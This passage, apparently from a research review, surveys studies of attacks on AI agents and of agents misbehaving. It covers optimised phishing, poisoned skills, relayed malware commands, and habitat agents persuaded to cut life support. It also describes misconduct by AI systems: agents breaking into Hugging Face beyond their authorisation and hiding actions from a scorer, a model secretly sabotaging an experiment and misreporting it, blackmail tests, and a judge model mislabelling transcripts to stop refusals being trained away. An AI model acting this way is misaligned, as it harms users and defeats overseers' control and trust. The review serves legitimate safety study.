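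Agents' performance on old phishing emails was a poor guide to their performance on new ones. Six agents caught every phishing email taken from public collections, mostly compiled in the 2000s. The researchers then had a language model write new emails and repeatedly revise its approach according to how each agent responded. The emails optimised against Qwen3.7-Plus fooled it every time, and it complied with 83% of them. Kimi K2.5 complied with 58%, Grok 4.20 with 25% and GPT-5.4 with 9%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash complied with none of the emails optimised against them, though Gemini complied with up to 18% of those optimised against other models.

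Tan and colleagues also used the results to write one general set of instructions for producing phishing emails, then tested the resulting emails on nine more agents without further revision.

| Agent's model | Complied with phishing emails |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 11 each |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo | 5 of 11 each |
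| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 11 |
| Qwen-Max | 10 of 11 |

The difference between the models is too large to attribute to chance, but the individual rates are imprecise. The Wilson formula gives a range of 21% to 72% for the true rate when the observed rate is 5 of 11, and 0% to 26% when it is 0 of 11.

The benchmark's detection rates are harder to interpret because archiving or ignoring an email counts as detecting it, so an agent that archives everything gets a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.8 "detected" all 11 phishing emails in this test, but it also reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from all nine legitimate ones. It explicitly reported only four of those nine, and archiving a routine message may be sensible. Still, the compliance rate is a better guide to whether an attacker would get anything.

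Emails that seemed to continue existing work were the most likely to fool an agent, while urgency and displays of authority were associated with less success. When the researchers replaced the appeals to earlier commitments with authority and urgency, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught every email. This seems to conflict with the result for the fraudulent guides, where removing the deadline made the attack much weaker. Context may explain the difference, since an urgent request from a stranger is a well-known sign of phishing, while a deadline on the sixth page of a helpful guide looks like part of the procedure.

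### Misleading material around a skill

An agent can also pick up false guidance from a skill. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 155 cases in which the user's request is harmless and the attack is in the skill or the files around it. Each case has its own script, which checks the results of the run for traces of the intended harm.

In 25 of the cases, the agent encountered misleading context, such as poisoned examples, false summaries or contaminated reference material. These attacks succeeded 58.7% of the time on average across nine combinations of model and harness. The rate was 32% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and 84% for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash. Attacks that redirected the agent through compromised software, such as a tampered loader, succeeded 19.2% of the time on average. Jin and colleagues suggest that agents are more cautious about changes to runnable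 code than about misleading text.

Five of the 25 cases used several misleading sources that supported one another. The wholesaler's assistant might find the attacker's account number on the invoice, in a supplier file and on a web page, and take the agreement as confirmation. Five cases are too few to show how much the agreement adds to an attack's success, since even five successes out of five would give an interval for the success rate of 57% to 100%. A proper test would run the same attack with one source and then with several.

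### Why these rates are higher than the competition's

The experiments differ in what they count as a try and as a success.

| Source | One try | Success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Any attempt, including abandoned ones | Harmful action, usually also hidden from the user | 0.5% to 8.5% by model |
| Korgul and colleagues | One run with a prepared attack | One click | 13% to 43% by model |
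| Jin and colleagues, misleading context | One run of a prepared case | Traces of the intended harm | 32% to 84% by system |
| Xu and colleagues | One scenario, with up to two runs | Harmful change on the server | 61% to 86% by agent |
| Tan and colleagues, general instructions | One email | Unsafe choice or draft | 0% to 91% by model |

Measured failure rates depend heavily on which attacks are selected. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded at least once in the competition and reran them on every model in the same scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate rose from 8.5% to 45%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.5% to 2.5%. In the other experiments, researchers chose, refined or optimised the attacks before they started counting, so their rates are closer to those from the reruns than to those from the original competition.

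Attacks that work on strong models also tend to transfer better than attacks that work on weak ones. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus. Korgul and colleagues likewise found that attacks that had fooled GPT-5 fooled the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that had fooled DeepSeek-R1. A benchmark built from attacks that worked on weak models will therefore make strong models look safer than one built from attacks that worked on similarly strong models.

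The success criteria are also looser outside the competition. A click is easier to obtain than a completed transfer, and neither Xu and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues generally required the agent to hide what it had done. The tasks differ too. An agent summarising email has no reason to follow instructions in a message, but one looking up a procedure is supposed to follow what it finds, so it could not do its job if it refused all outside guidance.

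Model age doesn't explain the higher rates. GPT-5.5 is more recent than any model in the competition, and the agent that used it had the highest failure rate against the fraudulent guides.

The experiment with the guides gives a rough idea of how much trust-building adds to these other differences. In the same 56 scenarios, four ordinary injection methods with no help beforehand succeeded between 20% and 32% of the time on average, already far above the competition's 3.2%. The full attack reached 71%. Only this further increase is evidence that agents rely more on a source that has helped them.

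### When another agent passes on the request

In the invoice case, the deceptive message might come from the assistant that screens the wholesaler's mail. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) reported an early and much-simplified version of this failure in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They used three routes to deliver a request to install malware to agents based on 18 models, each of which could install it on the computer it ran on.

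| Route | Models that installed the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| Typed directly to the agent | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Hidden in a document that the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Passed on by another agent that had read the document | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The 100% is the share of models for which at least one run of the attack succeeded. Each model was tested in up to 18 runs, with up to three runs for each of six versions of the attack. By the same standard, all 13 models in the public competition were vulnerable, including the one that resisted 99.5% of attempts.

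Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 refused the command when it was hidden in a document but ran it when another agent passed it on. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the sender wasn't the only thing that changed. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the instructions it was given. The command also arrived without the insistent text that surrounded it in the document and might have aroused suspicion. The models might also have run the command if a person had relayed it in the same way.

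In a follow-up with three of the models, the attack's success depended on the receiving agent's tools. When that agent could only run a basic network check, it took the network address from the message and ignored the malicious command attached to it, so the attack failed on all three models. The direct and document attacks still worked with the same restricted tool. When the receiving agent instead had a file-search tool that could also launch other programs, the attack worked on all three again.

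### One agent compared with a team

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) provides a fairer test of teamwork by giving the same job, model and tools to a single web-browsing agent and to a team of agents. The team had a dispatcher, an agent that held the user's passwords, and five specialists, who could pass work to one another. The attacker controlled only web content.

The study tested three attacks. In the first, an email led to a fake login page that asked for the user's stored password. In the second, a shopping site returned an error, and a planted forum post recommended a "fix" that sent the user's session data to the attacker. The third, which applied only to teams of agents, caused two agents to keep handing a task back to each other until the system crashed.

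| Attack | Model | Single agent | Team | Runs with a warning to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake login | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake login | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake login | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 6% |
| Fake login | GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 1% |
| False fix | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| False fix | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| False fix | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% | 0% |
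| False fix | GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% | 10% |
| Endless handover | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | n/a | 0% | 92% |
| Endless handover | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | n/a | 69% | 11% |
| Endless handover | GPT-5.2 | n/a | 83% | 0% |
| Endless handover | GPT-5.4 | n/a | 50% | 0% |

Each success rate covers 36 runs, 12 in each of three conditions: standard instructions, instructions with added security rules, and an extra planning step. The team did worse than the single agent in five of the eight comparisons, equally badly in one and better in two. The gap was very large in two comparisons. GPT-5.4 usually protected the password when it worked alone but usually gave it away as a team, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar change with the false fix. Malla and Siby think suspicious details disappear as agents summarise the task for one another. By the time a request reaches the agent with the passwords, the only information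 left may be that a colleague needs to log in.

GPT-5.2 was the exception, with lower rates as a team in both attacks. In the logs, 22 of the 26 unsuccessful attacks on GPT teams failed because an agent wrongly believed it lacked a tool it needed. The lower rate for the false fix therefore had little to do with caution, and the same mistake would also stop a legitimate task.

The false-fix results also depend on exposure, because some GPT agents gave up or misread the forum before they reached the planted advice. Counting only the runs in which the attack was delivered raises GPT-5.2's overall rate from 61% to 77% and GPT-5.4's from 62% to 70%. The fake login results needed no correction, because the user had asked the agent to follow the link and every run reached the page.

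Low exposure can also reflect good judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never reached the second of the two sites used in the handover attack, because in 92% of runs it recognised the first site's request as suspicious and warned the user. Malla and Siby rightly count these runs as successful defences rather than undelivered attacks. With the added security rules, single agents facing the false fix also often stopped before they reached the planted post, but teams with the same rules reached it almost as often as without them.

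Most other agents that resisted an attack did so without reporting it. GPT-5.4 defeated the endless handover in half of its runs and never mentioned it. At the wholesaler, an assistant that ignores a forged invoice without saying so protects that day's payments, but the bookkeeper doesn't learn that someone is attacking the firm and has no reason to block the sender. The attacker gained a little even from Claude Sonnet 4.6, despite its 0% rate. Without the added security rules, it told the first site its role in the team in every run before it became suspicious, and an attacker could use that information in a less obvious second attempt.

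## How often do agents turn rogue, with and without an attacker?

A rogue agent keeps working against its task, unlike an agent that mistakenly pays one forged invoice. Most of the experiments described so far stop at the first harmful action, so their results don't show whether the agent had gone rogue or made a single mistake. A few studies have followed agents for longer, or put them under pressure without an attacker. Rates of rogue behaviour in these studies ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the situation, but none of the studies shows how often agents go rogue in ordinary work.

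### Agents in charge of life support

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) reports the most detailed test with an attacker. Habdank put agents in charge of a simulated lunar habitat, with a system prompt instructing each agent to keep four crew members alive. Each agent worked up to 24 shifts of four simulated hours and read the habitat's instruments and a radio downlink in every shift.

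For the first six shifts, the downlink carried only true readings. From the seventh, an attacker added messages to the downlink, arguing in instalments that keeping the crew alive was not this agent's job. The attacker could not falsify sensor readings or touch any equipment. If the agent cut life support, it would see the carbon dioxide rise and crew members die, and it could restore the power at any time.

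Habdank kept the messages in each scenario the same and changed how the system prompt described the channel that carried them:

- Trusted: the messages are the agent's own commission, and it should treat them as its assignment.
- Peer: the messages come from a peer.
- Untrusted: the messages are of unverified origin and are not orders.
- Unlabelled: the messages are additional text, and the agent must judge their status.

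The study ran 893 episodes on eleven model versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. After an automated reviewer removed runs with technical faults, 720 episodes from ten versions remained. Some included the lethal attack, some a harmless version of it, and some no attack. No agent cut life support in the 38 full-length episodes without an attack, so the messages very probably caused the shutdowns in the other episodes.

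The table covers the lethal attack. A shutdown means the agent cut power to at least one of three units, two that remove carbon dioxide and one that makes oxygen.

| Model | Framing | Episodes | Shutdown | Still off at the end | Whole crew dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | Trusted | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Grok 4.6 | Peer | 41 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | Unlabelled | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Grok 4.6 | Untrusted | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
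| Grok 4.7 | Trusted | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | The other three | 18 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 | Trusted | 33 | 32 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 | Peer | 45 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 | Unlabelled | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 | Untrusted | 17 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 | Trusted | 33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 | Unlabelled | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Trusted, peer, untrusted | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Several | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

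The framing of the messages had a large effect. Grok 4.7 cut life support in all six episodes when the system prompt presented the messages as its commission, but in none of six when the same messages came from a peer. Grok 4.6 went from 15 out of 15 under the trusted framing to 0 out of 15 under the untrusted one.

To exploit the trusted framing, an attacker would need access to a channel that the operator has told the agent to obey, such as the wholesaler's own instructions to its assistant. Habdank does not estimate how hard that access would be to get. An emailed invoice is closer to the untrusted framing, under which only GPT-5.6 ever cut life support.

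The table is a poor guide to which company's models are safest. Habdank developed the attacks mainly against Grok and then used different scenarios for different model families. The samples are also small: Claude Sonnet 5 refused every time, but by the Wilson formula 0 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in half of its episodes, and a configuration error removed a line that should have appeared above its attack messages, so its results are weak evidence about framing.

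GPT-6's improvement over GPT-5.6 is too large to be chance, but Habdank tested GPT-6 with unrevised attacks that had worked on GPT-5.6. GPT-6 may be more robust in general, or it may only resist these particular attacks. It might also be better at recognising when it is being tested.

Grok 4.7 sometimes behaved badly even after recognising a test. It mentioned a simulation in its reasoning before the attack began in 54 of 72 episodes, compared with 6 of 84 for Grok 4.6 under the same system prompt. Five of the six Grok 4.7 agents that shut off life support under the trusted framing had mentioned a simulation before the attack. If those agents believed the crew was imaginary, the shutdowns are weaker evidence of how they would treat real people.

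Habdank tested whether agents resist a lethal request more strongly than a trivial one by running a similar attack that only asked the agent to skip a redundant second reading of the downlink. No model resisted the lethal attack significantly more often. Under the trusted framing, GPT-5.6 resisted it less often than the harmless one. Life support was off at the end of at least one shift in 13 of 17 episodes, while agents skipped the reading in only 5 of 17. The harmless attack may have been easier to reject because it made a claim that the agent could check against its own instructions. Even so, the result provides no evidence that agents will refuse whenever the stakes are high enough.

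### Agents that changed their minds

Agents cut life support in 90 episodes of the lethal attack. They restored it at least once in 45 of these episodes, and switched it off again in 26 of those 45. One GPT-5.6 agent restored life support in shift 19 because the crew's survival required it, then cut it again in shift 20 and left it off until the end.

It is hard to say whether such an agent "went rogue". The 17 trusted-framing episodes in which GPT-5.6 faced its main scenario show how much the answer depends on the scoring rule.

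| What counts as going rogue | Episodes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cuts life support at least once | 16 of 17 | 94% |
| Life support is off at the end of at least one shift | 13 of 17 | 76% |
| Life support is off when the episode ends | 1 of 17 | 6% |
| The whole crew dies | 0 of 17 | 0% |

A strict rule would count an agent as rogue even if it reversed its mistake within minutes, while a lenient rule would miss one that endangered the crew for days but happened to restore the power before the test ended. The cut-off is also arbitrary, because an agent that keeps reversing its decisions could be classified either way depending on when the last shift ends. Habdank therefore reports the commands, how long they persisted, and the deaths separately.

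GPT-5.6 and Grok agents seem to have restored life support for different reasons. GPT-5.6 agents restored it in 20% of the shifts that followed higher carbon dioxide readings and in 7% of those that followed the lowest readings, which looks like self-correction. Grok agents reversed a shutdown in only 1 of 36 episodes under the lethal attack. In a variant of the attack, a late message told the agent to keep all life-support settings in force, and all 17 of Grok's restorations came in the shift when that message arrived. Grok was apparently following the channel's messages both when it shut life support down and when it restored it.

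By the test suggested for the wholesaler's assistant, a misinformed agent changes course when the facts contradict it, and a rogue one finds a way to carry on. GPT-5.6 mostly behaved like a misinformed agent. Grok carried on while the crew died, but one Grok 4.7 agent that did so had reported the shutdown openly. Grok's obedience to the channel also suggests that it had no settled aim of its own. Grok would count as rogue under Snyk's definition, which includes compromised agents that act harmfully outside their function, but not under a definition that requires concealment.

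In 70 of the 90 episodes, the first shutdown came before any message had named the equipment. The agents had worked out the harmful step from the argument alone. Habdank concludes that operators should screen what an agent reads and also check its actions, as it takes them, against its standing duties.

### A case study with no rate

The habitat agents faced one attacker on one channel. In *Agents of Chaos* (not the review of the same name by Truong-Le and colleagues), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI researchers test a group of agents for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts, a shared chat server, persistent memory and command-line access, and they could edit their own operating instructions.

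The researchers used the agents normally and also tried to break them through impersonation, manipulation and planted text. The paper describes eleven cases, one titled "Agent Corruption". The cases included agents obeying people who were not their owners, agents spreading unsafe practices to other agents, and a partial takeover of a system. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. These false reports could have been concealment or error.

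These cases cannot give a rate because Shapira and colleagues did not count every attempt or repeat each attack a fixed number of times. They were looking for failures nobody had anticipated, and one clear example is enough to show such a failure. They also report some failed attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email.

The agents also showed little initiative. They could schedule their own work but rarely did, and they usually asked a person for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this. An attacker who wants a lasting effect on such an agent may do better to change its files or memory than to rely on it to keep working towards a goal.

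### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were persistent enough to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, though no attacker had told them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

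OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they left messages on an improvised board.

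About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the required proof without breaking into anything. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a proof obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, but hundreds of agents tried to deceive the one they expected. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

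The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents joined it. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 aimed to get access to the scorer or information about it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, with the usual filters for cyberattacks turned off for the evaluation.

Agents did this knowing that OpenAI had not allowed it. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that declined to take part because the activity was malicious. They also searched the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did.

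Agents also concealed what they did, mainly from the scorer. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, agents created false records to test ways of hiding their actions. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. In the clearest cases, agents wrote harmless-looking descriptions of malicious material sent to Hugging Face.

The incident supports several very different rates.

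| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched, if there were at least 20,000 | At most 3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | About 58% |
| Agents already active on the board when the attack took off | Over 90% |

The first rate includes agents that never found the board, so it reflects both low exposure and any reluctance to join. The last comes closer to measuring how agents behaved once their peers were attacking. None of these rates can be used as a general rate of agents turning rogue, because the agents did not decide independently. They recruited one another, assigned work and pressured hesitant agents, so the 700 cases are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones.

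The agents' influence on one another also makes it harder to separate induced from spontaneous behaviour. The group had no outside attacker, but an individual agent might have left Hugging Face alone if no other agent had invited it. In the sample of 100, a quarter cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. A researcher at OpenAI noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations, which could explain why they accepted such requests. If so, their behaviour would partly be a result of misplaced trust between agents.

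Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They found errors in its work and could not rule out deliberate deception. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it.

### Pressure instead of an attacker

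Researchers had been staging rogue behaviour without an attacker for more than a year before the break-in. The best-known experiments are Anthropic's June 2025 tests of what it called agentic misalignment. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a model was given access to a fictional company's email and learned of a conflict with its goal or that it might be replaced. In many cases it acted against the company to protect its earlier goal, sometimes by blackmail.

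In such a test, the tester gives the agent a reason and an opportunity to do harm, but nobody instructs it to, so the agent has to choose the harmful act itself. The wholesaler's assistant makes the same kind of choice when it approves disputed invoices to clear a backlog by a deadline. A prompt injection filter would find nothing to block, because the deadline and the invoices are genuine. If an outsider forged the deadline message to provoke the approvals, the same behaviour would count as induced.

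The original scenarios are no longer very informative about newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports replicating the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four models, with no harmful action in 48 responses. But there were only three responses for each combination of model, scenario and prompting method, and some of the blackmail responses broke off before the model had finished deliberating. The paper suggests that developers now train models to refuse these well-known scenarios, and that a real test needs less public ones.

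In the report that accompanied Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to publish full results for an expanded version of the tests. Because the model's output often mentioned that it was being tested, the company did not think the results would represent how the model would behave in a real emergency.

### Thirty-five less familiar scenarios

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and less dramatic set of tests, without the extreme urgency of the 2025 experiments. Its design draws on criminology's "fraud triangle", which explains fraud by pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. In each of 35 scenarios, an agent does two or three simple office tasks in a field such as finance or healthcare. While working, it finds both a threat to itself or its work, such as a planned shutdown or a loss of access to data, and an opportunity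 to misbehave.

Ten models each gave 25 responses per scenario. Zhang and colleagues then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table shows how often a model misbehaved in each version.

| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7% | 14.1% | 35.1% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 36.3% |
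| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the "Neither" column that agentic misalignment "does not occur spontaneously", meaning that it needs a threat or an opportunity. In the sense used here, all of it is spontaneous, because no scenario needs an attacker. The conditions are also not unusual. Opportunity alone led Grok 4.20 to misbehave in nearly a third of its responses, and most agents with useful permissions have opportunities every day.

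A language model scored the responses. Its judgements of misbehaviour agreed well with a human expert's in a sample of 105, though it sometimes misclassified neutral phrases as malicious. These errors hardly affect Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 62.1%, but they probably make differences between rates below 1% meaningless.

Some of the failures may also be unintentional. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of responses, but its reasoning showed in only 30% of its responses that it had noticed the threat and the opportunity, recognised that exploiting the opportunity would be wrong, and given reasons for its choice. An agent that doesn't understand the situation needs different training from one that understands it and misbehaves anyway. Zhang and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reliably show how it reached its decision.

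### Sabotage in the summer of 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) shares an author with the 2025 experiments. The researchers looked for serious failures in newer models, then measured how often each one recurred. In one scenario, a manager at a fictional AI laboratory has overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. In the transcript they describe most fully, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment so that it had no effect, then reported that the run had finished normally. It admitted the change only when the manager asked direct questions.

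Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an interference in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never hid one in 200 runs combined, but most of them interfered openly in at least some runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interfered openly in 11 of 20. Open interference still overrides the person in charge, but that person can undo it.

Another experiment gives better evidence about motive, because only one sentence changed between conditions. A model had to judge whether an AI agent in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was always no, because the agent had refused on ethical grounds. When the prompt said that transcripts marked "non-compliant" would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt said instead that "compliant" transcripts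 would be used this way, the rate fell to 3.3%. The stated consequence must therefore have influenced the model's answers.

Even with an explicit option to decline, Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a judge, gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls when the truthful label would have trained another model to stop refusing. This is a problem even though the motive might seem admirable, since some of the refusals concerned mass surveillance. A developer who relies on such labels would not know that the judge had changed them to protect the other model's behaviour.

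Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels in the same condition, between 1.1% and 14.4%. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as moral, and they warn that other models might mislabel transcripts about different concerns.

### Does resisting attackers make an agent safe?

A developer could argue, with some support, that an agent which resists manipulation is unlikely to go rogue. In Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted prompt injection best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst, and later models from the same two companies ranked at opposite ends in the tests with threats and opportunities. Training a model to respect its operator's wishes could plausibly help against both manipulation and rogue behaviour.

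But an agent can ignore every stranger and still misbehave while pursuing its own task. In 12 episodes in the habitat, GPT-5.6 Sol never cut life support when the attacker's messages arrived as peer traffic or without a label. In July, agents running on the same model joined the attack on Hugging Face after reading messages from their peers. The settings differ, and cheating on a benchmark is a far smaller step than killing a crew. The peers in July also offered help with a goal the agents already had, while the attacker in the habitat argued against the agent's goal. Resistance to arguments against a goal is poor evidence that an agent would resist offers to help with one.

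A low rate of spontaneous misbehaviour in one set of tests may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in 0.2% of responses in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios. In Lynch and colleagues' tests, it interfered with the experiment in over half of its runs, and it gave the wrong label in 82.2% of calls when the truthful label would have trained the refusals away.

One could object that these counterexamples are staged or exceptional. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures, revised them against particular models, and say that their rates are only rough estimates. The break-in at Hugging Face required many impossible tasks, agents with budgets large enough to run for days, and a flaw that let the agents communicate. None of these conditions apply to a wholesaler's invoice assistant.

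This is a good reason not to treat 55% or 90% as the chance that an agent will go rogue at work. But a single clear counterexample is still enough to refute the claim that resistance to attackers makes an agent safe. The break-in was also not entirely isolated. OpenAI's agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

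The dozens of incidents don't show how often agents turn rogue, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. Kumar and colleagues' registry, which includes 92 failures that involved no adversary, has the same gap. To estimate the frequency, a company would have to inspect a random sample of its agents' ordinary work for misconduct, including misconduct the agents had tried to hide.

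The sample would have to be large. If the wholesaler's assistant went rogue on one invoice in a thousand and handled forty invoices a week, it would go rogue about twice a year. A test of 20 invoices would miss this 98% of the time, and the wholesaler would need to inspect about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

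## Are attacks on an agent's setup, memory or training more reliable?

Even a sample of 3,000 invoices could miss an attack that is already in the assistant's setup and is triggered only by one particular invoice. Deeper access seems likely to make an attack more reliable, because a doctored skill, a false note in memory or an altered model is present whenever the assistant starts work, whereas a forged invoice has to fool the model each time.

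The evidence supports this only in part. Once an attacker's material is in place, it often takes effect in more than half of runs, far above the rates for ordinary emails and web pages in the public competition. But the rates don't climb steadily with access, and most of the experiments start with the material already in place. As when an agent misleads a person, the chance of harm is a product:

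P(harm) = P(the material gets in place) × P(it takes effect, once in place)

Most published rates estimate only the second factor, so they can be high even when an attack rarely gets that far.

### Skills that carry a hidden command

An attacker can hide a harmful command in a skill and wait for someone to install it. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had six language models describe each of 471 real Linux attack commands as routine work. They used these descriptions to create 2,826 skills, which told the agent to run the command before doing anything else. They then asked two coding agents to build a simple web app.

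Gemini CLI went along with the skill in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%, depending on whether the figure is corrected for judging errors. The results come from 5,629 completed runs, and which model wrote the description made little difference.

Success here means the agent wrote that it would run the command or had run it. A separate check of whether the command had actually executed confirmed it in only one run. Yang and colleagues blame their two-minute time limit and a restrictive test environment. They may be right, but then the experiment didn't measure how often the attack causes actual harm. The experiment also favoured the attacker, because the agents could act without anyone's approval and the user's request told them to look through the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without stopping to ask.

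For the two agents together, the success rate varied with the command's purpose, from 67.2% for commands that send data out of the system to 91.2% for commands that help an attacker gain entry. Most of that variation came from Qwen Code, which complied with only 38.5% of the commands that send data out, compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI.

Attacks seldom failed because the agent was cautious. The agents explicitly recognised a threat in only 2% of all runs. In about half of Qwen Code's failed attacks, the transcript contains no mention of the planted step, so the agent may simply have overlooked it. An attacker could probably prevent this by making the step more prominent.

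Real skills gave lower rates. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkillRisk*, collected 175,891 different skills from two public marketplaces and chose 263 risky ones. They paired each with a harmless request and tested each pair on 15 combinations of model and harness. The agents took the unsafe action in 17% to 53% of cases, depending on the combination.

| Type of risk | Agent took the unsafe action | Agent warned the user |
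|---|---|---|
| Authority expansion | 50.0% | 31.6% |
| Control-plane hijacking | 49.7% | 19.0% |
| Data harvesting | 34.6% | 57.0% |
| External state manipulation | 32.8% | 54.5% |
| Persistence implantation | 25.0% | 62.8% |
| Outbound exfiltration | 18.5% | 70.1% |
| Execution bootstrapping | 15.8% | 66.2% |

Control-plane hijacking compromises the context that steers the agent, such as its standing instructions. It is the most worrying attack in the table because it worked about half the time and the agent warned the user in fewer than a fifth of cases.

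Several differences could explain why these rates are lower than those for the purpose-built skills. Liu and colleagues told every agent to put the user's goal above the skill's instructions and to allow for risks the user might not know about. They also looked for evidence of the unsafe action itself. And 124 of the 263 skills became dangerous only when the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The average failure rate on these was 35.6%, compared with 22.0% on the plainly malicious ones. The wholesaler's assistant might reject a skill that steals passwords but accept one that updates supplier records whenever an invoice gives new bank details, because the wholesaler could want that.

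### Why agents follow installed skills

Malicious text is more likely to work in a skill than in an email because the harness presents the skill to the agent as trusted. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, 2026) searched 11 open-source agents for places where text from a skill could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a private file. They found 104 vulnerabilities and verified that each could cause harm. When they removed the skill and gave the agent the same text as a user's message, only 33 still worked.

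In OpenClaw, where the number fell from 24 to 1, the harness lists the installed skills and instructs the model to read and follow the matching one. Other harnesses load a chosen skill as the procedure for the current task. The model therefore has good reason to treat a skill's text as guidance, whoever wrote it.

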